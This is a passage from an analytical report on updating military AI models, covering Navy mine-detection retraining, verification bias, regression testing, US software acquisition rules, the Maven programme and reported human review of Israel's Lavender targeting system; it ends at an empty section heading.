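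A retrained model may be too big for the drone's processor, which has little spare memory or power. Latent AI's software shrinks the model, partly by quantisation, which stores its numbers less precisely. Using eight bits for each number instead of 32 cuts the memory they need by three quarters. Defense Innovation Unit's *Latent AI — AMMO* calls the loss of accuracy "minimal". But rounding can push a borderline detection below the threshold, so testers need to check the compressed version as well as the original. The Navy can then send the new model to the drone when it surfaces, without lifting the drone out of the sea.

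The project ran the whole sequence in autumn 2023 at an Integrated Battle Problem, a Navy exercise. Commander Eli Ford, a manager in the programme office, said that the team collected sensor data, trained new models "against an expanded threat environment" and put the updated models back in operators' hands. The project's best-known result, a 97 per cent cut in the time needed to update a model, came from this exercise, according to Defense Daily's *Navy, DIU Tout Fast-Paced Retraining Of Automatic Target Recognition For UUVs*.

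### How fast did the updates become?

DIU announced the result on 17 June 2024, and Verdict (2024) reported DIU's claim that updates now took a few days. Domino Data Lab (2024) gave a figure of two weeks the same day, but its later case study, *U.S. Navy makes mine detection intelligence more trustworthy with Domino*, gives six days. Latent AI's *Faster Threat Detection* repeats DIU's claim.

| Who gave the figure | Before | After |
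|---|---|---|
| DIU, June 2024, in ExecutiveBiz and Verdict | Six months to update | A few days, a cut of 97 per cent |
| Major Nick Ksiazek, DIU, 2024, in Bloomberg | Six months to deploy | Less than one week |
| Domino Data Lab, June 2024 (vendor) | 12 months to retrain, six months to deploy | Two weeks for each |
| Domino Data Lab, later case study (vendor) | 12 months to retrain, six months to deploy | Six days for each |
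| Latent AI (vendor) | Up to six months to update | A few days, a cut of 97 per cent |

A 97 per cent cut from six months leaves five or six days, which fits both Ksiazek's figure and Domino's later one. Two weeks would be a cut of about 92 per cent. Domino doesn't explain the change, although both of its accounts describe the same three contractor teams. The team may have become faster, or the company may have started counting differently. If retraining and deployment happen in sequence, six days for each makes 12 days. Domino's 2024 release also quotes DIU's director, Doug Beck, on updating drones when they come back, but its case study attributes the same words to Commander Ford.

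That error is small, and both officials and vendors report a very large improvement. It is reasonable to conclude that AMMO cut the update time from months to between several days and two weeks, at least in an exercise. It is less certain that the Navy routinely updates its drones that quickly.

Campbell said that the AI tools had halved the time needed to search the sea floor and that missions used ten fewer sailors and ended two days sooner. But neither DIU nor the vendors give the models' precision or recall before and after an update, so it is unclear how much the updates improved them. Weights & Biases passed three phases of government acceptance testing, which covered whether its software worked, was secure and could be installed automatically. Those are sensible tests of a tool, but a pipeline that passed them could still deliver a bad model.

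Axios' *Domino snags $16.5 million AI deal amid Pentagon software push* reported in 2025 that a new Pentagon award would extend the project beyond mines. In April 2026, while the Navy was clearing Iranian mines from the Strait of Hormuz, Domino won a contract worth up to $99.7 million. *US Navy turns to AI firm Domino for options* (Stone, 2026) reported that the software lets the Navy monitor models in the field, identify failures and push out corrections. Domino's chief operating officer, Thomas Robinson, said that drones trained on Russian mines in the Baltic could be ready for Iranian mines in a week instead of a year. That was a vendor's projection, and a Navy spokesman had no immediate comment. A week would also be enough only if the Navy already had suitable sonar images of Iranian mines to train on.

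Other military users still had trouble with training data. In September 2025, almost two years after the AMMO exercise, UxSAI (2025), a US military group seeking vendors for maritime computer vision, wrote that such software "rarely performs as intended" and misses or misclassifies objects. It listed training data, limited onboard computing and over-the-air updates as continuing difficulties. UxSAI may have overstated the problems to attract better products, but its call for vendors suggests that AMMO's solution had not been adopted everywhere.

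The Navy's AI strategy of July 2026 makes speed the main measure of success. The measure, "Mean Time to Effect", is the time naval forces take to turn raw data into an operational result. Unless the Navy also reports accuracy, a programme could do well on this measure by shortening the checks that catch bad updates.

### Collecting data aboard ships

In February 2026 John Phelan, then Navy secretary, announced a similar scheme for ships, the Data Edge Collection Kit, or DECK. He said it would turn ships into "learning systems", according to FedTech's *WEST 2026* (2026). Applied Intuition, a company that also works on driverless vehicles, delivered the first kit in March. DefenseScoop's *Navy program turns ships into continuous data pipelines for AI development* (2026) reports that the kit gathers thousands of hours of sensor data at sea and prepares it on board to update the ship's other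 systems. The kit also manages satellite bandwidth and installs updates with little work by sailors, according to The Defense Post's *US Navy’s New AI Data Engine Turns Ships Into Self-Learning Platforms*. Jason Brown, who runs the company's defence business, called it a "relatively nascent program".

In October 2026 Applied Intuition announced a contract, reportedly worth $25 million, to put a related system on five destroyers. The system uses cameras and infrared sensors to detect and classify nearby vessels, and warns the bridge of possible collisions. Nexithon Technologies' newsletter *The Navy Bought Data Plumbing, Not Robots* (2026) reports that the system sends selected clips ashore for retraining.

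Collecting video without asking sailors about it would save them time on a busy ship and give the developers far more data, but the video would come without labels. A sailor who was on the bridge may be the only person who knows that the "fishing boat" in a clip was a patrol craft, and the developers may lose that knowledge. Applied Intuition has not explained publicly how the kit selects its clips. If the system sends only clips in which the model detected a vessel, the developers will never see the vessels that the model missed.

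### Why clicks on flagged images mislead

Verification bias is the error caused by checking only some of a model's outputs, usually the positive ones. Suppose a model searches 1,000 images, 200 of which contain a vehicle. It flags 150 images, 120 of them correctly.

| | Vehicle | No vehicle | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 120 | 30 | 150 |
| Not flagged | 80 | 770 | 850 |
| Total | 200 | 800 | 1,000 |

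Precision is 80 per cent (120 of the 150 flagged images contain vehicles) and recall is 60 per cent (120 of the 200 vehicles were flagged). The operators see the 150 flagged images and click "accept" or "reject" on each one. If they judge every image correctly, the maintainer can work out the precision from their clicks. But the clicks contain no information about the 80 missed vehicles, so the log would look the same whether recall was 60 or 95 per cent.

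Now suppose the operators are in a hurry and accept half of the 30 false flags. The log then contains 135 acceptances out of 150 flags, so the measured precision rises to 90 per cent although the model hasn't changed. Fifteen images with no vehicle also enter the training data labelled "vehicle". If the operators accepted every flag, the measured precision would be 100 per cent.

A developer who needs examples of empty scenes may take them from the 850 images the model did not flag, assuming they are empty. That would mislabel up to 80 vehicles as "no vehicle", more than five times as many errors as the operators' careless clicks introduce. Retraining on those labels would teach the model to keep missing the same kinds of vehicles, perhaps those under trees or in snow, and the next round of clicks would not reveal the problem.

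A random audit avoids this circularity. If a reviewer searches 170 of the 850 unflagged images, chosen at random, they can expect to find 170 × 80/850, or 16, missed vehicles. Since the reviewer has searched one image in five, the maintainer can estimate that the model missed about 80 vehicles in all and that its recall is about 60 per cent. By chance, a sample of that size might contain anywhere from about nine to 23 missed vehicles, which would put the estimated recall between roughly 73 and 51 per cent. Even an estimate of 73 per cent would show that the model misses more than a quarter of the vehicles, which the maintainer could not have learned from clicks, however many there were.

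Audits take time, and in this example the reviewer has to search more images than the operators originally examined. When targets are rare, a random sample may also contain none. If one unflagged sonar image in 10,000 contains a mine, a random sample of 170 will include no mines about 98 times out of 100. The Navy could instead place dummy mines at known positions and count how many the drones miss, though dummies on an uncluttered practice range may be easier to find than real mines. It could also check more of the images that scored just below the threshold, where misses are more likely, as long as it corrects for this oversampling when it calculates recall.

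### Safeguards before and after an update

A second reviewer improves an audit most when working alone, without seeing the model's box or the first reviewer's answer. If two people each accept half of the 30 false flags, and their mistakes are independent, both will accept only seven or eight of the same ones. If the second person tends to agree with the first, both may accept all 15. Skitka found that pairs at the same screen made about as many errors as individuals, which suggests that a second reviewer often adds little when people work side by side. Two independent reviewers for every image would be expensive, so a programme might use them only for the audit sample and for labels that will enter the training data.

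Before a new version goes out, a tester can run a regression test, which checks whether an update has broken anything that used to work. The tester runs the old and new versions on the same labelled images and looks for negative flips, cases that the old version got right and the new one gets wrong. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, a 2026 study of language models, defines the negative flip rate as follows:

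negative flip rate = cases the old version got right and the new one gets wrong / all cases the old version got right

Suppose the old version is right on 800 of 1,000 test images and the new one on 850. The new version is more accurate overall, but it may still fail on images the old one got right. If it corrects 110 of the old version's errors but gets 60 of the original 800 wrong, the negative flip rate is 60/800, or 7.5 per cent. Whether the update is safe depends on what those 60 images show. If 50 of them show mines half buried in sand, the Navy should not use the new version on a sandy coast.

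Flips like these are most likely when developers add new categories, according to *Mitigating Negative Flips via Margin Preserving Training* (2025). The AMMO exercise was meant to produce this kind of update, by teaching a drone to recognise a new type of mine. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (2026) found no signal that reliably predicted which correct answers an update would break, so a programme needs a test set with enough examples of every condition its users care about.

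A staged release is useful because no test set will cover everything. The Navy could load a new version on one drone in five and leave the others unchanged for a few missions. Or it could run the old and new versions on the same recordings and ask people to check only the images on which the versions disagree. That saves a lot of labour, but it won't reveal mines that both versions miss.

If the new version performs badly, the team can roll back to the previous one. To do this, it needs a stored copy, a way to deliver it and someone with the authority to order the rollback. The published accounts of AMMO describe version tracking but not who decides on a rollback or what evidence would justify one. A rollback also leaves the training data unchanged, so if bad labels caused the fault, developers have to find and remove them or the next retraining will bring the fault back.

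### Updates that break users' habits

People who use a model for long enough learn where it fails. An analyst may know that the truck detector works well on open roads and poorly under trees, and check its boxes accordingly. An update can change where the detector fails, which immediately makes the analyst's knowledge out of date.

Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019) measured this effect with a game in *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams*. Online workers sorted box-like objects into defective and sound, with advice from an AI that was right 80 per cent of the time. They could accept the advice, earning 4 cents if it was right and losing 16 if it was wrong, or pay for a certain answer and earn nothing. The AI's errors followed a pattern, such as failing on blue squares, so players who learned it could make money. After 75 of the 150 rounds, an update raised the AI's accuracy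 to 85 per cent. Players did better if the update introduced no new errors. When it fixed some errors but added others in unfamiliar places, they did worse than people who had kept the less accurate version, because they had to learn the pattern again.

The game was simple, and players found out after each round whether they had chosen well. Analysts seldom get feedback that quickly, so they might take much longer to notice that a model had begun to fail in new places. But analysts can examine the image themselves, while Marvin's players had no way to judge the objects.

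Bansal and colleagues also tested how often ordinary retraining causes this problem. They trained models on 200 examples and then on 5,000, for tasks such as predicting deaths in hospital. They then calculated a compatibility score, the share of the old version's correct answers that the new version also gets right. This equals one minus the negative flip rate. In the worst case the score was only 40 per cent, even though the new model was more accurate overall. Adding a penalty for new errors during training often raised compatibility considerably with little loss of accuracy, but beyond a certain point, further gains in compatibility reduced accuracy.

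Users may not notice a bad update by themselves. *Assessing Policy Updates* (2025) cites research by Zhang and colleagues in which people often went on trusting a system after an update had made it worse. It also cites a finding that just telling users about an update can help repair trust after a failure. A useful notice would also describe how performance changed, for example "better on rocky seabeds; now misses more half-buried mines". SE-ML recommends telling people how their feedback has improved a model, to encourage them to send more. A notice could tell operators, for example, that 40 corrected images of fish traps went into the new version.

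The best update rate is therefore hard to choose. A new version every six days would mean about 60 a year, compared with four on the 18th Airborne Corps's 90-day cycle. Auditing 170 unflagged images per version would mean checking more than 10,000 a year, and operators would hardly have time to learn how one version behaves before the next arrived. The Navy has good reason to accept this extra work and disruption when it faces a new type of mine, because the old model may not recognise it at all. It might do better to hold back a gain of one percentage point and combine it with other improvements in a single release.

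### Units without a connection

Most of these arrangements need a connection to send data out and bring updates in. A submerged drone has none, and a warship may lose its satellite connection through jamming or switch off its transmitters to avoid detection. In an article listed under CIMSEC's *Future Tech*, John Babick writes that the first question a destroyer's second-in-command should ask is whether an AI tool will work "when the satellite link drops".

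A model stored on board will usually keep running when contact is lost, but its maintainers can't see how well it is working. Their dashboard may keep showing the last report it received, so a drone that has been out of contact for nine days can appear healthy unless the dashboard also shows the age of the data. Units will also end up with different versions of the model. If a fault turns up in version 12, the team ashore needs to know which ships still carry it and how to warn them without sending a large file.

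Units can at least share data with one another. In 2024 DIU and the Navy tested software from three companies in Project COD, the Common Operational Database. According to ExecutiveGov's *Defense Innovation Unit Announces Results of Maritime AI Project*, the project was meant to help uncrewed systems work with poor or no connections by letting devices in the same area exchange sensor data. A boat could then receive a nearby drone's detections, but the operators of both would still not know whether those detections were right.

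A disconnected unit has to keep its own records until the link returns. If a ship can then transmit only 100 images in a short satellite window, it could send 60 flagged images and 40 random unflagged ones, which would let developers check at least a small sample for misses. They would learn least about misses from the 100 detections with the highest scores. Even without a connection, the crew can display the model's version and the date and place of its last test.

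## Changing requirements while a system is in use

Faster retraining helps operators little if the requirements leave out something they need, such as detection in snow. The US armed forces used to settle requirements years before delivery, but rules that took effect in 2020 let software programmes revise them while people are using the system.

### Requirements fixed in advance

From 2003 the armed forces sent many of their requirements through the Joint Capabilities Integration and Development System (JCIDS). A service wrote a document describing something its forces could not do, and a council of senior officers validated it. An opinion article in Breaking Defense (2025) claims that one document took 800 days to approve. In that time, the 18th Airborne Corps could have completed almost nine of its 90-day development cycles. The article celebrates the decision to abolish JCIDS, so the example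 may be an extreme case.

Fixing requirements early makes some sense for a ship, which is very expensive to change once the yard has cut the steel. Software is easier to change, but the Pentagon bought it in much the same way. O'Hearn and Smith explain in *Transforming Acquisition for Speed, Agility, and Effectiveness* (2026) that the older rules relied on infrequent, major reviews. The rules did not formally require programmes to contact users' representatives or measure the value of what they delivered. A mistake in the requirement could therefore remain uncorrected until operators received the finished system.

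### What users can decide

The Department of Defense's *Operation of the Software Acquisition Pathway* (2020) sets out the alternative, the Software Acquisition Pathway. A programme on the pathway must show that its software works in operational use within a year of first committing money to development, and must then deliver new capabilities at least once a year. Three documents connect the programme to its users.

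| Document | Who writes it | When | What power it gives users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability needs statement | The operational community drafts it and the sponsor approves it | Before full development, with a review at least yearly | Users describe and rank what they need |
| User agreement | The sponsor and the programme manager | Before full development, with no set interval for revision | It commits users' time and settles who decides on priorities, trade-offs, acceptance and readiness to deploy |
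| Value assessment | The sponsor and the user community | At least yearly once the software is in the field | Users judge whether the benefits were timely and worth the cost |

The sponsor is a senior official who represents the users and secures funding. The needs statement stays general, for example "find military vehicles in the weather we expect in northern Europe". The details go into a backlog, a ranked list of work that developers can reorder as they learn more.

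A product owner, who usually comes from the operational side, manages that list day to day. The Defense Acquisition University's *User Agreement (UA)*, guidance for the people who run these programmes, allows the product owner to "prioritize and change requirements (large and small)". That is a lot of authority compared with JCIDS. But if the users can't spare anyone for the job, the programme office may fill it, and then the people responsible for delivering the software also decide what its users need most.

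An ordinary operator has much less power. An analyst who sees the detector fail in snow can tell her unit's representative, if it has one, but she can't order a repair. O'Hearn and Smith of the Software Engineering Institute report that user agreements are often too removed from users' daily work or leave out some kinds of user. Some programmes also copy their old, detailed requirements into the new needs statement, which defeats its purpose.

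The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, had found similar trouble before the pathway existed. In 2019 it reviewed four software-heavy military programmes and found that their efforts to involve users were often unsuccessful, partly because Pentagon policy lacked specific guidance on when and how often to consult them. The pathway supplied some of that guidance. But GAO later found that programmes were applying modern software practices inconsistently, according to Lugo and Davis (2026), in *Is US Defense Acquisition Ready to Acquire AI-Enabled Capabilities?*

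### The reforms of 2025 and 2026

In March 2025 a memo from the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, made the pathway the preferred route for all software development in weapons and business systems, and made two faster types of contracting the default (Department of Defense, *Directing Modern Software Acquisition to Maximize Lethality*, 2025). That August he and his deputy, Steve Feinberg, ordered the Pentagon to close JCIDS within 120 days and return requirements to the individual services, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Hegseth Cuts JCIDS in Move to Speed Weapons Development*.

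The end of JCIDS mattered less for software than for tanks or aircraft, because programmes on the pathway had been largely exempt since 2020. One expert quoted by Breaking Defense (2025) asked whether the Pentagon would be "moving faster in the right direction". Another, Greenwalt, said it was unclear how the new arrangements would account for the needs of combatant commanders, who run operations but do not buy most equipment.

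*Accelerated Mission Software* (2026), the newest policy from the Department of War (the Pentagon's new name), goes further. It took effect in September and covers almost all military software in use, whatever its cost. It makes "frequent deployment of working software" the main way to refine requirements, and directs programmes to test continuously rather than treat testing as a final gate. Programmes on the pathway must keep their user agreements and value assessments, and the policy encourages others to adopt them. Developers must also build in ways to collect users' opinions and record how they use the software.

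### A complaint about snow

Suppose an analyst in northern Norway reports in January that the truck detector fails in snow. The first step is triage, which means working out the type of fault and its urgency. A maintainer collects the images with missed trucks and runs them through the same version of the model at its normal threshold. If the model now finds the trucks, the unit may have set its threshold too high, and a support desk can fix that the same day. If the model had already drawn boxes around the trucks and the analysts overlooked them, they may need training or a clearer display. If the trucks still have no boxes, the fault is in the model.

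A hurried support desk can easily mistake a software problem for a training problem. Suppose the detector boxes 45 of every 100 vehicles in snow. The programme sends a trainer, who teaches the analysts to search snowy images by hand, and they find another 30. The unit now finds 75 in 100, the complaints stop, and the desk closes the case. But the detector's recall in snow is still 45 per cent, and the analysts are doing work that the Army bought the software to do.

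This can happen without anyone acting in bad faith, because a trainer can arrive next week and a new model takes longer. Training is also useful until the fault is fixed. Patriot crews in 2003 would have been better off if someone had warned them about false classifications that testers had already found. But it is a mistake to remove the fault from the backlog because users have learned to work around it.

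Next, the product owner has to turn "fails in snow" into something a tester can measure. For example, the requirement might read: "In daylight images with snow on more than half the ground, the detector must find at least 80 per cent of military vehicles, with precision of at least 85 per cent. Recall on snow-free images must not fall by more than two percentage points." The precision figure stops developers from meeting the recall target just by lowering the detection threshold, and the last sentence stops them from improving detection in snow by making it much worse elsewhere. If the needs statement never mentioned winter, the sponsor should amend it too.

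The test needs snowy images that developers have not used for training. If the new version finds 43 of 50 vehicles, its measured recall is 86 per cent, but the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about 74 to 93 per cent, so the true figure could easily be below the target. If it finds 172 of 200, recall is the same but the interval narrows to about 80 to 90 per cent. The 200 also have to be different vehicles in different scenes, because repeated frames of the same parked truck add very little information.

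Somebody must then decide whether the new model needs fresh approval before release. Lugo and Davis applied the pathway's planning rules to an imaginary AI targeting programme and, for comparison, to an ordinary flight-planning application. The rules generally suited the flight planner. For the targeting system, they gave explicit support on testing but only partial support on data, security and traceability, human oversight, and management after fielding. They set no clear trigger for retraining or reauthorising a model, so a programme might approve a substantially different model as a routine software update.

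One analyst made all these ratings, and a real programme office might fill the gaps on its own. But Lugo and Davis may be too generous in crediting a 2025 memorandum from the White House budget office with useful rules on monitoring, rollback and standards for new versions. The memorandum exempts AI used as part of a national security system, a category that would normally include targeting software.

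After the release, the programme has to go back to the unit in Norway. A reviewer can search a random sample of images without boxes for missed vehicles, and ask the analysts whether they still look for vehicles by hand. The pathway requires only one release a year, and a version that arrives in May will not process snowy images for months. If the yearly value assessment takes place in July, the analysts may have nothing to report about winter, and a reader could take their silence as evidence that the repair worked.

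### When popularity counts as value

An analyst's complaint has to compete with those of other users. The Defense Acquisition University's *Value Assessment* suggests measures that include accuracy, workload, trouble reports, the number of users and their satisfaction. In one example, software gets the top rating, "Exceptional Value", because it gained 500 users a month when the programme had expected 100. In another, it gets the same rating because satisfaction rose from 63 to 72 per cent. Neither figure measures whether the software's outputs are right.

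The guidance also suggests the net promoter score, which companies use to measure customers' enthusiasm. Users say on a scale of one to ten how likely they are to recommend the product. The score is the percentage who answer nine or ten minus the percentage who answer six or less. Suppose 1,000 people use the truck detector, of whom 600 are enthusiastic and 200 unhappy:

net promoter score = (600 − 200) / 1,000 = 40 per cent

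Now suppose that ten of the enthusiasts move to Norway, find that the detector misses most vehicles in snow, and become unhappy. The score falls only to (590 − 210) / 1,000, or 38 per cent, even though the failure affects everyone who works in snow. If those ten people never learn what the detector missed, the score won't change.

Choosing representatives carefully solves only part of this problem. The Defense Acquisition University warns that if one unit supplies too many representatives, the software may suit that unit and serve others badly. It recommends including representatives from every user community, in numbers that match the programme's goals. That protects the programme from a loud minority, but ten people in Norway could still be outvoted on priorities every time by hundreds who want a quicker menu. A product owner can guard against this by ranking dangerous faults by the harm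 they could do, however few people report them. Civilians near a target, who may suffer most from a wrong label, are not users and have no representative in the agreement.

### Maven becomes a formal programme

According to CSIS, Palantir claims that the number of Maven users doubled every six months for more than two years, which implies about 80,000 users by spring 2026. On 9 March 2026, Feinberg ordered that the Maven Smart System become a program of record, a formal programme with its own line in the defence budget, by the end of September.

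Feinberg wrote in a memo that the Maven Smart System transition would "ensure use of rigorous testing and evaluation standards" and create clear accountability for performance (quoted in DefenseScoop, *DOD components face 'aggressive' timeline for Maven Smart System transition*, 2026). The memo contained almost two dozen instructions. The Pentagon's research and engineering office would take over responsibility for accepting the system's security risks, and the Army would manage all of Maven's contracts, as Manson also reported in *Pentagon to push AI battlefield integration with focus on Maven* (2026). Feinberg let the research office adjust the deadlines if a task would harm the delivery of Maven to its users.

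These changes are useful for anyone with a complaint, because a permanent budget can pay for training, repairs and testers, and a single programme office makes it easier to find out who is responsible. But the published accounts of the memo don't give an accuracy standard or name an independent tester. They also don't mention a user agreement or a value assessment, so it isn't clear how much say Maven's users will have.

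In DefenseScoop's *Feinberg’s new Maven directive sets AI-enabled decision-making as ‘the cornerstone’ for CJADC2* (2026), Emelia Probasco, who studied Maven's use in the Scarlet Dragon exercises, said that it had lacked formal training because it was not a program of record, and that the services needed a signal to start providing it. She also thought Maven had succeeded because it had "very little structure", and worried that formal status might squash the innovation that made it popular. Her worry is reasonable, since soldiers in Scarlet Dragon could take a complaint straight to an engineer. With tens of thousands of users, however, an informal arrangement would favour those who know the engineers.

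The Pentagon appointed a new director for the programme in the summer, though some sources questioned its early impacts, Vincent reported in *Pentagon appoints new Maven Smart System program director*. Defense One reported that by September the Pentagon was extending Maven to logistics, force readiness, supply chains and budgeting. A budget analyst and a targeting officer may now want different things from the same developers. The developers also need different tests to catch a wrong figure in a spreadsheet and a wrong label on a vehicle, even if both appear in Maven.

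When one command solves a problem, others may not hear about it and could spend months rediscovering the same fault. In April 2025 GAO examined the Pentagon's effort to connect its command-and-control systems, of which Maven is now a major part. CSIS quotes GAO's finding of "limited awareness of experimentation lessons learned", along with duplicated work between the services and restrictive data rules.

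### Use first or test first

Advocates of fielding software early argue that nobody can write down everything a system must do until operators have used it. Maven is good evidence for this. Its developers learned about flickering boxes from analysts in Somalia. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's AI chief, said the department learned from the Iran war that planners needed to compare operations with a 90-day picture of the munitions available. He told a conference in September 2026 that doing things the way the department always had was "the most risky course of action". Delay does put troops at a disadvantage, because they must fight with the old system while they wait for a better one.

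Others want independent testing before a system reaches combat. A tester can place vehicles in the snow and count how many the detector misses, which users in a war usually can't do. Independence matters because a programme manager with a deadline and a vendor with a contract both have reasons to judge results leniently. In combat, the first evidence of a fault may be a death. Maven's software changed after the 2026 strike on a school in Minab, Iran, too late to help the people there.

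The two sides are partly talking about different faults. Missing features and awkward screens show up more readily in use, but tests with known answers are better at revealing missed objects and wrong labels. It would be sensible to let users try a new budgeting page early and correct it as they go. But a detector that helps to choose targets should first pass an independent test in the conditions where commanders mean to use it, and then stay under observation, because no test will cover everything. In an emergency a commander might reasonably accept less testing, but the operators should know which conditions are untested.

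US rules allow both approaches. Congress generally bars major weapons programmes from full production until they have completed initial operational testing, in which typical users test the system in realistic conditions. The Pentagon does not treat programmes on the software pathway as major programmes, even if they cost enough to qualify. The Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, who reports independently to Congress as well as to the defence secretary, can still put a software pathway programme on an oversight list and must then approve its test strategy. If a programme is not on the list, the official who oversees it approves the strategy.

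The director's office issued a manual on operational testing of AI-enabled and autonomous systems in December 2024, and the Chief Digital and AI Office has published its own frameworks for testers. Lugo and Davis found that this guidance covers the right subjects, including how performance varies with conditions. But much of the detail is in supplementary documents, and a programme office that overlooks them may test a model as if it were ordinary software.

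Under the September 2026 policy, operational testing continues, but testers are to rely more on evidence that the software collects automatically, provided it is realistic enough. This will save time in checking whether the system crashes or responds slowly. It is riskier for checking accuracy, because operators' clicks don't reveal trucks the system missed. Testers are also supposed to plan early and watch development as it happens, which requires staff.

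In May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation to shrink from 94 military and civilian staff to 46 and to end its contractor support. The Pentagon said that the office had been doing redundant work and that the cut would save more than $300 million a year. Testing will continue, because the services' own test organisations carry out most operational tests. But independent experts will probably have less time for each programme, just as the Pentagon is buying more AI and updating it more often.

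Britain has put more emphasis on naming who is responsible for AI. JSP 936, a Ministry of Defence directive of November 2024, covers AI systems throughout their lives and requires the main defence organisations to appoint Responsible AI Senior Officers. These officers may lack the staff to test a model, and can be as keen as anyone to see it in service. But if a British unit in Estonia complained about a model's performance in snow and the complaint stalled, the unit would at least know whom to ask outside the programme.

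## Human review and field repair in Gaza and Ukraine

Some operators can see a system's errors, as when an analyst notices trucks that it missed. Others approve outputs for weeks without learning which were wrong. The most disputed case is the Israeli army's use of software to identify suspected militants in Gaza. Ukrainian drone crews, by contrast, often watch through a camera as the weapon reaches its target.

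### How Lavender scored people

+972 Magazine's *‘Lavender’* (2024), an investigation with the Hebrew-language outlet Local Call, draws on accounts from six Israeli intelligence officers who served in the Gaza war. They described Lavender as a machine-learning system that scored almost everyone in Gaza from 1 to 100 on how likely they were to be a militant. It learned the characteristics of known members of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad, then searched for them in the rest of the population. A 2021 book by the commander of Unit 8200, an Israeli intelligence unit, describes a similar machine and gives examples of suspicious characteristics, such as sharing a WhatsApp group with a known militant and changing phones every few months.

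The army chose a score above which a person became a potential target. Four of the officers said that Lavender had marked some 37,000 people, and a senior officer, identified only as B., said this was the peak. The number kept changing because the army kept changing the threshold. B. said that on days when the army ran short of targets, it attacked people with lower scores, and at times the system picked out police officers and civil defence workers.

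Some of these errors may have started in the training data. A source who had worked with the data science team said the team used the term "Hamas operative" loosely and included employees of the Hamas-run Internal Security Ministry in the data, though he did not consider them militants. A model trained on such examples will treat some civilian patterns of communication as signs of militancy. An officer who rejects one wrongly marked policeman does not change how the model rates the others.

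### Where the 10 per cent came from

About two weeks into the war, the sources said, intelligence staff manually checked a random sample of several hundred people Lavender had selected. They judged that it had correctly identified affiliation with Hamas in 90 per cent of cases. The army then allowed officers to adopt Lavender's lists without examining the intelligence behind each name.

A random sample was a sensible way to measure precision, and this one was large enough. If staff checked 300 names and found 270 correct, the 95 per cent confidence interval would run from about 86 to 93 per cent. But they measured "affiliation with Hamas", which is broader than membership of its military wing, so a checker might have counted a civilian official as a correct result. The checkers could also compare the score only with intelligence, and if they used the same phone records as the software, they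 could repeat its mistakes.

The figure also applied only to the threshold in force at the time. Suppose 10,000 people score above the first threshold and 9,000 of them are militants. The army then lowers the threshold and adds 10,000 more people, of whom 6,000 are militants. Precision falls to 75 per cent for the whole list and is 60 per cent among the new names. An officer relying on the original check would expect 2,000 mistakes among the 20,000 names, but there would be 5,000.

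A 10 per cent error rate across all 37,000 names would mean 3,700 people were wrongly marked. This is not an estimate of deaths, because the sources did not say how many marked people the army attacked, and the error rate may have changed with the threshold.

### Approval in 20 seconds

B. said he spent about 20 seconds on each target and handled dozens a day. He checked only that the person was a man, which he could usually tell from a voice. The armed groups had no women, so a woman's name on the list probably meant the software had made a mistake. At 20 seconds each, 37,000 names would take about 206 hours, or roughly a working week for five people.

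The check would catch some errors but miss most of those B. described. He said a common mistake occurred when a militant gave his phone to a son, an older brother or another man. If 100 of 1,000 marked people are not militants, and 20 of those 100 are women, the reviewer would reject the 20 women and approve the other 980 people, including 80 civilian men. The log would show 98 per cent agreement with the system, although the system was right about only 90 per cent of the people it marked.

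If engineers trained the model on that log, they would label 80 civilians as confirmed militants. The 20 rejections would help the model identify women but not phones that had changed hands. +972 Magazine does not report that the army retrained Lavender on such a log, but the approvals would have been useless for retraining because they added no evidence to the score. An officer who examined the intelligence and found that a phone had passed to a suspect's brother in October could have reported a specific fault for an engineer to fix, an outdated link between a number and a person.

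Keating (2026) discusses Lavender alongside automation bias in *Human oversight won't solve AI warfare's risks*. If the sources are right, that term fits these officers only loosely, because unlike the participants in the laboratory studies, they said they did not have to look at the evidence. Training them to be more sceptical would therefore have changed little unless the army had also given them time and permission to investigate.

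### What reviewers learned after a strike

In earlier wars, Israeli intelligence checked after an assassination whether the target had died and how many civilians had died with him, partly by listening to relatives' phone calls. The sources told +972 Magazine that, to save time, the army dropped this check for junior suspects marked by AI. Officers received a report on whether the building had been destroyed, but they did not know whether the suspect was dead and could not tell from the report whether he had been a militant.

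They sometimes learned of a mistake. One source described a man whom the army believed to be at home at 8 pm. By the time the air force bombed the building at 3 am, he had moved his family elsewhere, and two other families with children were inside. The error was in the timing, so even a perfectly accurate score for the man would not have prevented it.

The software that estimated civilian deaths also lacked feedback. According to the sources, it took the number of people who had lived in a house before the war and reduced it by the share of the neighbourhood thought to have left. A house with ten residents in a neighbourhood thought to be half empty counted as holding five people, even if displaced relatives had moved in. Unlike in earlier operations, the army did not watch the houses to check these estimates, and without a count after the strike it had no way to discover that they were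 too low.

### The army's account

The Israel Defense Forces (IDF) denies that it used AI to select people for attack. In a reply to the Guardian, it called Lavender "simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence and denied using any AI system that identifies militants or tries to predict whether a person is one.

IDF (2024), a longer statement that the army updated in October 2026, describes its targeting procedure. An intelligence analyst must examine the evidence independently, and an authorised intelligence officer must approve the target. Specialists then give legal and operational advice, and a commander decides whether to strike after weighing the military advantage against the expected harm to civilians in that case. An analyst may not rely only on a person's presence in the Lavender database. The statement says such tools reduce the risk of error, but it gives no figures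 for the error rate or the time analysts spend on each case.

The IDF adds that commanders judge proportionality on what they know before a strike, not on its results. This is a reasonable way to judge a commander's decision, but improving later estimates requires knowing the results. If a commander acts in good faith on an estimate of five residents and 15 people die, somebody has to count the dead and report the number back, or the software can repeat the error in later strikes.

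Part of the disagreement may come from a gap between written rules and practice. An order can require independent examination while officers under pressure treat a voice check as enough. But the two accounts can't both be right about what the army authorised, since the sources say it officially permitted officers to adopt the lists.

The best evidence supports the sources' description of the army's tool. In a 2023 lecture at Tel Aviv University, the head of Unit 8200's data science and AI centre described a system that found "dangerous people" by their resemblance to known militants. He said his team ranked the results and set a threshold. Israeli media reported the lecture at the time, before the dispute over Lavender began. He also insisted that people made the final decisions, so the lecture does not support the claim about 20-second reviews.

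### What outsiders have been able to confirm

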